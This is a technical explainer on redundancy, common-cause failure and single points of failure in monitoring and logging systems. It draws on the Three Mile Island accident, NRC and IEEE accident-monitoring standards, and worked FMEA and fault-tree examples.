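# Redundancy and Common-Cause Failure in Monitoring and Logging Systems That Must Work During Incidents

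## What monitoring must do during an incident and how it fails

Monitoring means observing a system while it runs, so that people or machines can act in time. Logging means recording what the system did, for use during or after an incident. Nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, data centres and companies that run large AI models all depend on both. The instruments and logs usually share something with the system they cover, such as a switchboard, a network or the same few people, so an incident that damages the system can also take away the information needed to understand it. The usual defence is redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function. The main threat to redundancy is common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two or more components.

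Many of the methods for dealing with monitoring failures during incidents come from nuclear engineering, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed how badly a control room full of instruments could serve its operators.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as it should have, but a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling water. Rising pressure had opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a separate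 drain line.

The operators did not know. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, the control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. What the operators had was a light that tracked the electric power used to open the valve. When the power went off, they assumed the valve had shut. INL, the Idaho National Laboratory, which later reviewed more than 100 references on the plant's instruments, found that the indicators could show only whether the valve's solenoid coil had power. They carried no information about the valve's position. So the light showed the command and not the result, and nothing was wrong with the light. (After the accident the NRC required a direct indication of valve position.)

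The crew also had evidence from the drain pipe below the valve, which reached 285°F. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F there indicated that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the crew had grown used to readings around 200°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the high temperature to leftover heat.

The water level in the pressurizer also misled the crew. Water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam was pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the system emptied. The crew took the high level to mean that the whole cooling system had plenty of water, and an operator shut down one of the two emergency injection pumps and cut back the other. No instrument directly measured how much water covered the core.

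Meanwhile, about 100 alarms had gone off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to have "thrown away the alarm panel". The printer that listed the alarms ran more than two and a half hours behind events and jammed at one point.

The plant computer printed question marks when the temperature sensors above the core read more than 700°F, so technicians measured the sensors' voltage by hand. A few readings came out at around 75 millivolts. NRC staff explained in a memo to an NRC commissioner that the published tables for that kind of sensor stopped at about 55 millivolts, or 2,500°F. A technician had apparently extrapolated past the end of the table to get 4,000°F. Collins wrote in *TMI Accident*, another NRC memo, that these sensors could not give a true reading above about 2,700°F. The high voltages may have occurred because heat, radiation and chemical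 reactions had changed the metal of the sensors.

The number was therefore meaningless as a temperature, but INL reports that parts of the core reached at least 2,800°C (more than 5,000°F). Anyone who dismissed the readings because the instruments were broken would have missed that the reactor was severely overheated.

### Detecting, guiding and reconstructing

Monitoring and logs have three jobs in an incident: to detect the trouble, guide the response and let investigators reconstruct events afterwards. One sensor can contribute to all three, but each job needs quite different data, and needs them for a different length of time.

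To detect an incident, operators need a few clear signals quickly. At Three Mile Island, the useful period for detection ran from when the valve stuck until the core began to emerge from the water, which INL places 114 to 120 minutes into the accident. An instrument with a narrow range is often good enough for detection, because operators only need to see that a reading is abnormal. Adding more signals can easily make detection worse, as the alarm panel did.

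Guiding the response demands more of the instruments. They must read correctly in conditions far from normal for as long as people are still making decisions. The operators took fifteen and a half hours to restore heat removal, which they did by restarting a coolant pump. One of the pressure records covered only values above 1,600 pounds per square inch, and for most of the accident the pressure was below about 1,700. That range suited normal operation but left out most of what a crew would want to see during an accident.

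Reconstructing an incident requires many measurements, taken close together in time and with synchronized clocks. INL describes how investigators worked out when molten material fell to the bottom of the reactor vessel. The neutron count, the coolant pressure and the temperature in the cold pipes all jumped between 224 and 226 minutes. Any one of these measurements alone would have been ambiguous. The highest temperature recorded in the containment building was 93°C, but calculations from the pressure record gave a peak of 650°C during a brief hydrogen burn. The thermometers had survived, but the plant had not stored their readings often enough to capture the burn. Investigators were still using these records years later, and INL says the main insights took at least a decade.

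That hydrogen burn also shows that a measurement can help investigators later without helping the response at the time. At 1:50 p.m. on the day of the accident, people in the control room heard a thud, and a strip chart recorded a pressure spike of 28 pounds per square inch. A supervisor looked at the chart within a minute or two, but the staff attributed the spike to a possible instrument malfunction and the noise to a slamming ventilation damper. Nobody recognised an explosion until late the next day. The pressure record was accurate, and investigators later made good use of it.

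### The basic terms

A channel is the whole path that carries one measurement, from sensor to display or record, including the cables and connectors between them. INL found that failures at Three Mile Island often began in these parts.

For the other terms it helps to imagine something simpler than a reactor, say a chemical tank that must not overflow.

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function continues if one of them fails. Two float gauges on the tank provide redundancy. If both gauges feed a single display, that display is a single point of failure, meaning a component whose loss alone defeats the function.

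Channels are independent when the failure of one neither causes another's failure nor makes it more likely. Giving each gauge its own cable, power supply and display makes the gauges more independent. Independence is harder to obtain and check than a second gauge, and a drawing that shows two gauges is not evidence that they are independent.

Diversity means performing the same function in different ways, so that one defect is less likely to disable them all. If sticky residue can jam the floats in a tank, the owner might replace one with a pressure sensor at the bottom.

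In a common-cause failure, two or more components fail from one shared cause, such as a flood that shorts out both the float gauge and the pressure sensor. Common-mode failure is the narrower case in which the components also fail in the same way, as when residue jams two floats at the same height. Many older sources use "common-mode" for both. At Three Mile Island, for example, the core flood tanks, which hold emergency water, had four level monitors, and three of them corroded severely after their seals failed.

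A latent failure stays hidden until a test or a real demand reveals it. A tank's high-level switch might rust solid in March without anyone noticing until the tank overfills in October. At Three Mile Island, data from the acoustic system for detecting loose metal parts suggested that its sensors still worked, but investigators who inspected its components found radiation damage.

A control is fail-closed if the activity it governs stops when the control is lost, and fail-open if the activity continues. If the gauge signal disappears, for example, a fail-closed control stops the filling pump and a fail-open control lets it keep running. The terms are confusing because they describe the activity rather than the position of a valve, yet an engineer would also say that the relief valve at Three Mile Island "failed open". The safe setting depends on the activity. A pump filling a tank should stop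 when the signal is lost, but a pump cooling a reactor should almost certainly keep running.

### No reading, a frozen one, a wrong one or a late one

A failed channel can leave its user in four different positions.

An instrument may give no reading at all, as when a screen goes blank or the computer shows question marks above 700°F. A reading may also freeze, as when a display keeps showing the last number it received after its cable has come loose. A frozen reading stays roughly correct while conditions are steady, so people rarely notice the fault until conditions change. An instrument stuck at the end of its scale is a similar fault. George Kunder, who ran technical support at the plant, arrived that morning to find the pressurizer level pegged at the top of its range while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen.

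Errors in readings can be large or small. The plant's staff or contractors had installed a water-level transmitter on a steam generator incorrectly, and it read too low whenever the generator was steaming. A small electrical leak across one of the plant's platinum thermometers could shift its reading by about 3°F, which nobody would notice by looking at the reading.

A late reading may be accurate but out of date. The alarm printer's entries recorded real alarms and were useful for reconstructing the incident, but they did not show the plant's current state, which operators needed to decide what to do next.

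A blank display is often safer than a plausible false value, because people who see a blank know that information is missing and look for it elsewhere. If they see a believable number instead, they have no reason to look, and may use it to explain away the true ones. The relief-valve light had this effect on the crew, who found other explanations for the hot drain pipe. Because a dark light meant "closed", a burnt-out bulb would also have looked just like a closed valve. Many industrial sensors avoid this problem by representing zero with a small electric current, usually 4 milliamps. A dead wire carries no current, so the receiving equipment can distinguish a broken channel from a true zero reading, such as an empty tank.

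A blank reading helps only if somebody treats it as a fault. Software that converts a missing value to zero turns a safe failure back into a dangerous one. An alarm that is normally silent has no blank state, because it is also silent when it has failed.

Wrong readings usually come to light through comparison with other data. Investigators discovered the badly installed transmitter by checking its record against other water-level data from the steam generator. With only two channels, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel to believe. A different kind of measurement can settle the question. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, during the cleanup after the 2011 accident, the reading from one thermometer on reactor 2 began to rise while readings from others nearby were falling. TEPCO, the plant's owner, found that the radioactivity of the air leaving the building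 was within its past range and that levels of radioactive caesium had not risen. One would not expect either result if the reactor were really heating up. A second thermometer of the same type, on the same cable run, would have provided much weaker evidence.

### Why incidents are the worst case for independence

Channels that share a room or a power supply usually behave as if they were independent, because nothing is disrupting either. But the same incident that makes people need the data can also disrupt the shared room or power supply, causing several channels to fail at once.

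INL attributes the sensor failures at Three Mile Island mainly to a combination of moisture, heat, pressure and radiation. The accident exposed many instruments to all four at once. The in-core sensors suffered most, and the radiation monitors in the containment building also failed. INL argues that an instrument's "environment" should also include its power, cooling water, compressed air, calibration and maintenance, since losing any of these can disable equipment that the steam didn't reach.

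People and capacity are shared as well. By late morning, radiation in the control room had risen above permitted levels, and the staff put on protective masks, which made it hard for them to talk to each other. The alarm printer fell behind because the accident produced alarms faster than it could print them. A second printer of the same speed, fed the same list, would have fallen behind too.

Pressure transmitters and the neutron detectors outside the core kept working, and INL found no functional damage from the heat of the hydrogen burn. INL also reports speculation that most of the moisture problems would have appeared eventually without the accident. If so, a plant in commercial operation for only three months already had weaknesses that an accident could expose all at once.

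Suppose each of two channels fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. If whatever disables the first always disables the second, the chance is one in 100, and the second channel adds no protection. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Methods for estimating that conditional probability come later, but it is rarely safe to assume that it is still one in 100.

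Channels can fail together without affecting each other. Suppose that one occasion in 50 is an incident that fills the room with steam, that steam gives each channel a separate one-in-two chance of failing, and that nothing else ever harms them. Each channel fails one time in 100 overall, but both fail together one time in 200, which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Both fail in one steam incident out of four, and these incidents are the only time anyone badly needs them. A test on an ordinary day would show no fault in either channel because there would be no steam.

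## Deciding what must be monitored and for how long

A nuclear plant has thousands of instruments, and building them all to survive steam, radiation and the loss of normal power would cost too much. Somebody has to choose which ones must keep working, and for how long. The US rules are useful to study because the NRC tried two different ways of making that choice.

### What is law and what is guidance

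The legal requirements are short and appear in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), which includes a set of General Design Criteria for reactors. Criterion 13 requires instruments that can track the plant's condition over the ranges expected in accidents. Criterion 19 requires a control room from which operators can keep the reactor safe in an accident, and equipment elsewhere that can shut it down promptly. Criterion 64 requires monitoring for radioactivity inside the containment building, along the discharge paths and in the surroundings. A provision that the NRC added after Three Mile Island, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(xix), goes further by requiring certain licence applicants to provide instruments adequate for monitoring the plant after an accident that damages the core.

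To decide which gauges to install, engineers turned to the NRC's *Instrumentation for Light-Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants to Assess Plant and Environs Conditions* (1980), better known as Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 1.97. A regulatory guide describes a method that the NRC staff will accept. A plant owner may use another method but must persuade the staff that it satisfies the law. Standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) have no legal force of their own and matter to US plants mainly because the NRC endorses some of them.

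The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let plants deviate from the General Design Criteria without first obtaining an exemption. Comments closed on August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 26, 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

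### From a list to a method

Revision 2 lists the variables to monitor in a table for each of the two common reactor designs, and gives each variable a range and one of three categories. Category 1 instruments must withstand accident conditions, keep providing information to the crew despite any single failure, and run on the plant's standby power. Category 2 instruments must also withstand the conditions they will face, but they need only a highly reliable power source and have no single-failure requirement. For Category 3, good commercial equipment is enough.

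By October 1982 the staff had changed their position on some of the listed variables, as NRC (1982) explained when proposing Revision 3. That revision kept the approach of listing variables. The NRC contrasts Revision 4, from 2006, with the earlier lists because it endorses flexible, performance-based criteria from IEEE standard 497. In the 2002 edition of that standard, the IEEE working group had decided to provide rules for selecting variables instead of naming them. It also tied the design requirements to the importance of each type of variable, whereas the old guide could put variables of one type into any of three categories.

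The 2016 edition (IEEE, 2016) extended the standard to severe accidents, in which the fuel has been damaged. The International Electrotechnical Commission adopted the same text as IEC 63147, *Criteria for accident monitoring instrumentation for nuclear power generating stations* (2017). Revision 5 of the US guide, the NRC's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), endorses the 2016 edition with some exceptions and appears to be the latest revision as of December 2026. Existing plants may keep following earlier guidance while the basis of their licence stays unchanged, so the 1980 categories are still worth understanding.

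An inspector can check a list in an afternoon, but the list fits only the designs and accidents its writers had in mind. Selection criteria can fit a new design, but the result depends heavily on the plant's own procedures. If the procedures omit a decision, the selection will probably omit the instrument needed for it.

### Six types of variable

IEEE 497 sorts variables by how people use them. The first five types go back to the 1980 guide. That guide assigns the categories in the last column to the "key" variables, which most directly indicate what the crew needs to know. Backup measurements are generally Category 3.

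| Type | What the crew uses it for | Reactor example | Category in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Taking a planned safety action by hand because no automatic system takes it | Level in the tank feeding the emergency pumps, at a plant where the crew must switch the pumps to another source before the tank empties | 1 |
| B | Checking that a safety function is succeeding | Water level in the reactor, for core cooling | 1 |
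| C | Seeing whether a barrier to radioactivity has failed or might fail | Radioactivity of the cooling water, which rises when the metal cladding around the fuel leaks | 1 |
| D | Checking whether a particular system is working | Position of a relief valve | Generally 2 |
| E | Measuring a release of radioactive material | Radioactivity of gas leaving the vent stack | Generally 2 |
| F | Managing an accident after fuel damage | Containment pressure, when the crew must decide whether to vent | None; added in 2016 |

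A variable can belong to several types, in which case its instruments must meet the strictest requirements that apply. Types A, B and C have the strictest requirements.

Relief-valve position gets only the middle category, even though the Three Mile Island crew badly needed it, because a crew that can see the core losing water can add more without knowing which valve is open. A correct valve indicator also gives little information about water escaping through a broken pipe.

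### What each instrument must be able to do

An instrument's range should keep it on scale throughout the accident. The NRC observed in 1980 that designers had sometimes chosen a range to suit the setting of an alarm or automatic trip. A gauge with such a range stops being useful shortly after an accident begins. For containment pressure in a boiling-water reactor, the guide specifies a range up to three times the design pressure if the containment is concrete, and four times if it is steel. If one instrument can't cover such a range with enough sensitivity, the plant should use several with overlapping ranges.

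How accurate a monitor must be depends on the decision it supports. The monitors for radiation inside the containment have to cover levels from 1 to 100,000 roentgens an hour, and the guide accepts an overall error of a factor of two. That is accurate enough because a crew mostly needs to know which power of ten it is dealing with.

How fast an instrument must respond depends on how fast the variable changes and how long people take to act. Automatic systems handle the first moments of many accidents, because operators may not yet know what has happened. The instruments that people read can therefore often be slower than the ones that trigger a shutdown. The guide notes that monitoring channels do not usually need response-time tests.

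The required operating time is how long an instrument must keep working in accident conditions. A 1980 industry standard divided accidents into fixed time phases, but the NRC left those out of its guide because the right periods vary from plant to plant. It instead required an instrument to survive for as long as the control room needs its information. A Type A instrument might be needed for an hour, until the crew has taken the planned action and confirmed the result. A Type C instrument has to last while the barrier it monitors is still at risk, which could be months. Designers can build the sensor to withstand the conditions or put it somewhere protected. The requirement covers the complete channel, so a sensor that could last a month provides only eight hours of monitoring if its battery runs out by then and nobody can recharge it.

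For the strictest category, no single failure may deprive the crew of the information they need to judge the plant's safety and bring it to a safe condition. The designer has to assume that this failure occurs in addition to everything the accident has broken. The rule covers power supplies and other supporting equipment as well as the instruments.

Two redundant channels can each meet that requirement and still share a weakness. The 2016 standard has a separate criterion for common-cause failure, which the 1980 guide lacks. The guide relies on separation and on proof that the equipment can withstand the accident. IEEE lists the loss of the reactor protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey through a common-cause failure among the events that prompted the revision. Digital equipment makes the criterion more important, because two channels running the same software can contain the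 same bug however far apart they are.

If the plant computer also uses a signal from an accident channel, the signal must pass through an isolation device that stops an electrical fault in the computer from disabling the channel. Under the 1980 guide, the device counts as part of the monitoring equipment and must meet the same standards. Technicians must also be able to reach it for maintenance during an accident.

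Power for the strictest category comes from the plant's standby sources, with batteries wherever even a momentary interruption would matter.

The guide also says that instruments should measure the variable directly wherever practicable. An indirect measurement is acceptable only if analysis shows that it is unambiguous, a test the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island would have failed. Where possible, the guide has the crew use the same instruments in accidents as on ordinary days, because people read familiar gauges better. Daily use also gives the crew a chance to notice a fault before an accident.

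### When two channels disagree

Suppose one gauge shows the water 3 metres above the fuel and the other shows half a metre. Averaging them is the worst response, because 1.75 metres is probably wrong whichever gauge has failed.

When two readings disagree, the operators should first check whether either is frozen or off the scale. They should also consider which instruments can withstand the conditions, and the 1980 guide has plants mark the accident instruments on the control panels for this reason. If the operators still can't resolve the ambiguity, and it could lead them to defeat a safety function or fail to carry one out, the NRC wants the plant to have already provided another channel. This can be a third independent channel of the same kind or one that measures a different variable with a known relationship to the first.

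A third identical gauge allows a majority vote, which can reject a gauge that has failed independently. But if an accident has affected two gauges in the same way, they outvote the correct one. Water-level gauges on boiling-water reactors are vulnerable to this. They typically compare the pressure of the water in the vessel with that of a column of water in a reference pipe outside it. If an accident heats the containment and the vessel loses pressure, the water in the reference pipe can boil away, making the gauge read too high, as happened at Fukushima. All the reference pipes may be in the same hot space, so several gauges can fail this way at once.

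Core temperature gives a different kind of evidence about water level. At 1,000 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 545°F, and a mixture of water and steam stays near that temperature. A sensor reading of 900°F is therefore strong evidence that part of the core is dry, whatever the level gauges show. The 1980 guide listed core thermocouples, with a range of 200°F to 2,300°F, as the diverse check on water level in these reactors. But while the fuel is under water, they read about the same whether the surface is half a metre or three metres above it, so they can't settle the disagreement in the example until cooling has begun to fail. A third channel that measured level in a different way would settle it earlier.

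Without further information, the crew should usually act as if the more dangerous reading were true. For water level, that normally means trusting the lower reading and adding water, although a crew worried about overfilling may consider the higher reading more dangerous. It is better to settle this in the procedures beforehand than during an incident.

### One variable from decision to requirement

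Water level in a boiling-water reactor shows how a monitoring decision becomes a specification. The range below comes from the 1980 guide, and the other numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

The decision is whether the crew must start another source of water before the fuel is exposed. They need the height of the water above the top of the fuel, and they need it early enough to act. Suppose the level could fall by 10 centimetres a minute, the crew need 8 minutes to start a pump, and the gauge lags by 1 minute. The water will fall 90 centimetres between reaching the action point and the arrival of new water. If the gauge may also read 30 centimetres too high, the crew must act when it shows 120 centimetres:

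10 cm per minute × (8 + 1) minutes + 30 cm = 120 cm

If heat in the containment increases the possible error to 80 centimetres, the action point rises to 170 centimetres. A less accurate instrument can be tolerable if there is room for the extra margin, but the crew will sometimes take emergency action unnecessarily.

The range has to extend well below the action point because the crew will still need readings to make decisions if the first attempt fails. The guide calls for coverage from the bottom of the core support plate, which is below the fuel, up to the main steam line or the top of the vessel, whichever is lower.

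The duration follows from the decision as well. The fuel will go on boiling water away long after shutdown, so the crew must keep checking that the supply is keeping up. Suppose the plant would need 30 days to install a lasting cooling system with its own instruments. The level channels then have to work for 30 days. The requirement might read:

> Two electrically independent and physically separate channels must show reactor water level from the bottom of the core support plate to the main steam line or the top of the vessel, whichever is lower. For 30 days after the accident begins, each must read within 30 cm of the true level in steam at 340°F, with a delay of no more than 1 minute. No single failure may leave the crew without this information. Both channels must run on standby power with battery backup. If the channels differ by more than 60 cm, the crew must have a third, different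 indication that shows which to believe.

The 60 centimetres is twice the permitted error. Two gauges within specification could differ by that much if one read 30 centimetres high and the other 30 low, so any larger gap means at least one is out of specification.

### Using the procedure elsewhere

The same steps work for systems other than reactors. The designer first lists the decisions people will have to make in an incident, then writes down the data each decision needs, the worst conditions in which the data must arrive, and how long the decision stays open.

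The owner of a chemical tank might list three decisions: whether to stop filling, whether to evacuate the site, and whether to send somebody in to close a valve by hand. The tank already has a level gauge, which informs the first decision. The third depends on the concentration of vapour beside the valve, which perhaps nobody has thought to measure. If the owner had only asked how to make the existing gauges more reliable, this gap would have stayed hidden. The worst conditions for monitoring might be a spill during a power cut, and the owner would need vapour readings until the clean-up was over, long after the level had stopped mattering.

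If nobody would act differently when a reading changed, the measurement probably doesn't belong on the list, though it may still be worth recording for investigators. According to the IEC, the nuclear standard likewise excludes instruments that a plant intends solely for historical recording. Protecting what the crew needs may therefore leave investigators short of evidence, so a plant that wants a good record has to specify it separately.

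### Accidents missing from the list

The procedure's main weakness is that people can only list decisions for accidents they have thought of. Type A is the clearest case, because by definition it covers planned actions in design-basis accidents, the ones the plant's designers had to provide for.

In 1980 the NRC had already specified very wide ranges for variables such as containment pressure to allow for events nobody had foreseen. A gauge that reads up to several times the design pressure is useful whatever caused the pressure. Type B and C variables help for a similar reason, because they cover core cooling and the state of the barriers, which matter in almost any accident, including one that no procedure describes.

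Type F goes further by assuming the fuel is already damaged, so no one has to predict how the damage happened. IEEE added it after several events, including Fukushima and a tornado at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Plants choose Type F variables to suit their severe-accident guidelines, which replace the ordinary emergency procedures once the fuel is damaged. The crew may also use any other instrument that still works.

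But this is only a partial answer, because someone still has to write the guidelines, and if they omit a decision, the plant may lack the instrument needed to make it. The IEEE standard also leaves out accidents beyond the design basis in which the fuel is still intact, even though those are the ones where good information could still save the core. The Type A to E instruments may well survive such an accident, but the standard does not require designers to prove it. The NRC also did not intend to impose Revision 5 on existing licence holders, so a plant can operate lawfully without having selected any Type F variables under it.

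The NRC's 2026 proposal may also move the boundary between expected and unexpected accidents. It would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the regulations, with draft guidance that uses data-backed thresholds to sort accidents between them. It would also change the definition in the rule on proving that electrical equipment can survive accident conditions. Clearer thresholds could make the sorting more consistent, but they could also let engineers exclude an accident judged too rare when they decide what an instrument must withstand. The estimate of how rare the accident is would therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the instrument.

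## Finding single points of failure

The water-level specification above requires that no single failure leave the crew without a reading. To check this, reviewers have to agree on what counts as one failure, then go through everything the two channels depend on and work out what would happen if it failed, which a count of the gauges would not show.

### The single-failure criterion

The single-failure criterion is the design rule that a safety function must survive any one failure and its consequences. Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, which contains the General Design Criteria, defines a single failure as an occurrence that causes the "loss of capability of a component to perform its intended safety functions". Several failures that result from one occurrence count as one. If a motor catches fire and the fire burns through the cables above it, the loss of both counts as a single failure that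 the design must withstand.

The definition distinguishes active components, which have to move or switch to do their job, from passive ones such as pipes and cables. Designers of electrical systems must assume that passive components can fail too, so the search has to include a monitoring channel's cables and connectors. The regulation still listed passive failures in fluid systems among matters awaiting proper definition on August 26, 2026, when CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, last checked the text.

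IEEE standard 379 turned the criterion into a procedure. It covers the electrical power, instrumentation and control parts of a plant's safety systems, according to IEEE (1994). Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, list the failures that a system must withstand together. Put in order, the analysis goes like this:

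1. Choose an event that the system must handle, such as a broken pipe, and assume all the damage and false signals that come with it.
2. Assume that every failure which could exist without any test or alarm revealing it has already happened.
3. Choose one more failure anywhere in the system.
4. Add everything that this failure causes.
5. Check that the function still works, then go back to step 3 and choose another failure.

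People outside the nuclear industry tend to leave out step 2, but it can change the result. If one of the chemical tank's two float gauges can jam without anyone noticing, because the level is usually steady, the analysis starts with that gauge already jammed. The single failure in step 3 can then disable the other gauge, so the pair does not satisfy the criterion.

If two float gauges can both jam unnoticed, the analyst has to start by assuming that both are jammed, and adding a third gauge of the same kind doesn't help. The owner has to make the failure detectable, perhaps by having someone lift each float once a month.

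The NRC first endorsed the standard, with conditions, in the 1973 version of Regulatory Guide 1.53. It did not revise the guide for 30 years, during which IEEE published four more editions of the standard and plants chose which edition to use when they modified their equipment. *Draft Final Revision 1 to Regulatory Guide 1.53* (2003), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, describes this history and recommends an update. The new version of the guide endorsed the 2000 edition. Among other things, the later editions had added advice on digital computers and on using probabilities to exclude some failures from the analysis.

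The last full edition of IEEE 379, from 2014, is no longer active because IEEE removes standards that go ten years without a revision. Its successor, IEEE 379.1 (IEEE, 2024), is a guide to applying the single-failure criterion. The requirement itself is in clause 5.1 of IEEE 603-2018, so a buyer who wants a supplier to satisfy the criterion should cite that clause in the contract rather than IEEE 379.

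### Working upward from the components

The procedure needs a list of failures to try, which failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) can produce. The analyst starts by listing the components, then writes down each way a component can fail and what each failure does to the whole system.

It matters that the analyst lists the *ways* a component can fail, and an example from Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, which grew out of a training course for NRC staff, makes this clear. Two amplifiers work in parallel, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the system failed only when both amplifiers failed independently, it would fail one time in a million. But amplifiers fail in different ways. In 90% of failures the circuit goes open, and the other amplifier carries on. In 5% the amplifier short-circuits, which defeats the whole system even though the other amplifier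 is healthy. The remaining 5% are assorted faults that the handbook treats as equally serious, to be cautious. The chance that one amplifier alone brings down the system is then:

2 × 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.0002

That is one in 5,000, or 200 times the figure for two independent failures. Monitoring equipment can fail in the same way. If two sensors share a network and a fault makes one flood it with junk messages, the other's readings may not get through. Someone who recorded only "sensor fails" would miss the effect on the second sensor.

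For a monitoring system, the table is more useful with a column for whether anybody would notice each failure. Every failure marked "no" goes into step 2 of the IEEE procedure.

FMEA handles combinations of failures poorly. A patient team can examine all 600 single failures in a system of 200 components with three failure modes each, but the same system has about 179,000 pairs of failures in different components, too many to examine by hand. Vesely and colleagues describe a table for pairs but consider it feasible only for fairly simple systems. They also warn that the work can turn into filling out forms, and that one analyst can't expect to find every fault in a complex system.

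NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for years, partly because an early attempt to calculate the chance of mission success had produced a discouragingly low number. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency made more use of fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Working downward from the loss

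A fault tree starts with the loss to be avoided, called the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those things, and so on down to failures of single components. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

Suppose a plant measures one pressure along two paths, A and B. Each path has a sensor and a link that carries the signal to a recorder. Each sensor and each link fails with probability 0.01. The two recorders run on the same power supply, which fails with probability 0.002. To keep the example small, assume the recorders never fail. The top event is that the plant has no record of the pressure.

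```
No record of the pressure (OR)
 |-- Power supply fails: 0.002
 |-- Both paths fail (AND)
      |-- Path A fails (OR)
      |    |-- Sensor A fails: 0.01
      |    |-- Link A fails: 0.01
      |-- Path B fails (OR)
           |-- Sensor B fails: 0.01
           |-- Link B fails: 0.01
```

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if it stops being enough when any one failure is taken away. "Power supply and sensor A" is a cut set but not a minimal one, because losing the supply is enough. Writing "+" for OR and "·" for AND, with P for the supply, S for a sensor and L for a link, the tree becomes:

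Loss = P + (S<sub>A</sub> + L<sub>A</sub>) · (S<sub>B</sub> + L<sub>B</sub>)

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives five minimal cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 0.002 | 83% |
| Sensor A and sensor B | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 4% |
| Sensor A and link B | 0.0001 | 4% |
| Link A and sensor B | 0.0001 | 4% |
| Link A and link B | 0.0001 | 4% |
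| **Total** | **0.0024** | |

A shorter calculation gives the same total. Each path fails with a probability of about 0.02, so both fail with probability 0.02² = 0.0004, and adding 0.002 for the supply gives 0.0024. The exact figure is slightly lower, 0.002395, because simple addition counts some overlaps twice. Vesely and colleagues say that adding the cut sets in this way is generally accurate to within 10% when the total is below 0.1, and errs by overestimating the probability of failure.

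The power supply accounts for five-sixths of the risk although it is five times as reliable as any sensor or link. It is also the only cut set with one member, and therefore the only single point of failure. As the handbook points out, a rule that no single component may defeat a system means that the system may have no single-component minimal cut sets, so an analyst can check compliance by reading the list of cut sets. Before checking, the analyst has to treat any component that could fail undetected as already failed. If sensor A could fail unnoticed, for example, marking it as failed would make sensor B and link B single points of failure as well.

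The tree also makes it easy to compare ways of spending money:

| Change | Chance of losing the record |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0024 |
| Halve the failure probability of every sensor and link | 0.0021 |
| Add a third path on the same supply | 0.0020 |
| Give each recorder its own independent supply | 0.0005 |
| Give each recorder its own supply, but feed both from a switchboard that fails with probability 0.001 | 0.0015 |

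Better sensors and a third path help very little here, though most people would probably think of them first. Separate supplies cut the risk to a fifth. In the last row, a switchboard that was not in the original tree removes most of that benefit.

### Where the probabilities come from

A failure probability such as 0.01 for a sensor depends heavily on how soon somebody would notice that it had failed. If a component fails at a constant rate λ and only a periodic test can reveal the failure, the failure goes unnoticed for half the interval T between tests on average. The chance that the component is dead at a random moment is then roughly λT/2, if the test is perfect and repairs are quick.

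A sensor that fails on average once every 50,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours has a probability of 1,000 / (2 × 50,000) = 0.01 of being out of order at any given moment. If it is tested only twice a year, the probability rises to about 0.04. If an alarm reports the failure at once and a technician replaces the sensor within 10 hours, the probability falls to 10/50,000, or 0.0002. Adding an alarm that detects a dead sensor can therefore reduce this probability more than installing a much more reliable sensor.

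Failure rates are rough estimates. Vesely and colleagues care about the order of magnitude and say they do not believe in greater precision. A more serious weakness is that the multiplication in the cut-set table assumes the two failures in each pair are independent. If both links run through one cable tray, the chance of losing both could be far above 0.0001. The handbook says that when a tree has no single-component cut sets, its total may be far too low for this reason, and is then useful mainly for comparing designs. The beta factor, covered in the next section, is one way to correct for this.

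### What fault trees miss

A fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers credible and that lead to the chosen top event. The top event in the tree above is a missing record, so the tree does not cover a record that exists but contains a frozen, wrong or late value. Each of those needs its own tree. Inadequate clocks, for instance, would not appear in the example.

Faults outside the system boundary are missing too. In another example from the handbook, the designers duplicate everything inside a system whose parts fail one time in 1,000, and calculate that the system will fail one time in a million. They have left out events outside the boundary that have a probability of one in 10,000. Those events didn't matter much before the duplication, but now they account for most of the risk, and the calculated figure is about 100 times too low. Any analysis that produces an extremely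 small number has probably left something out.

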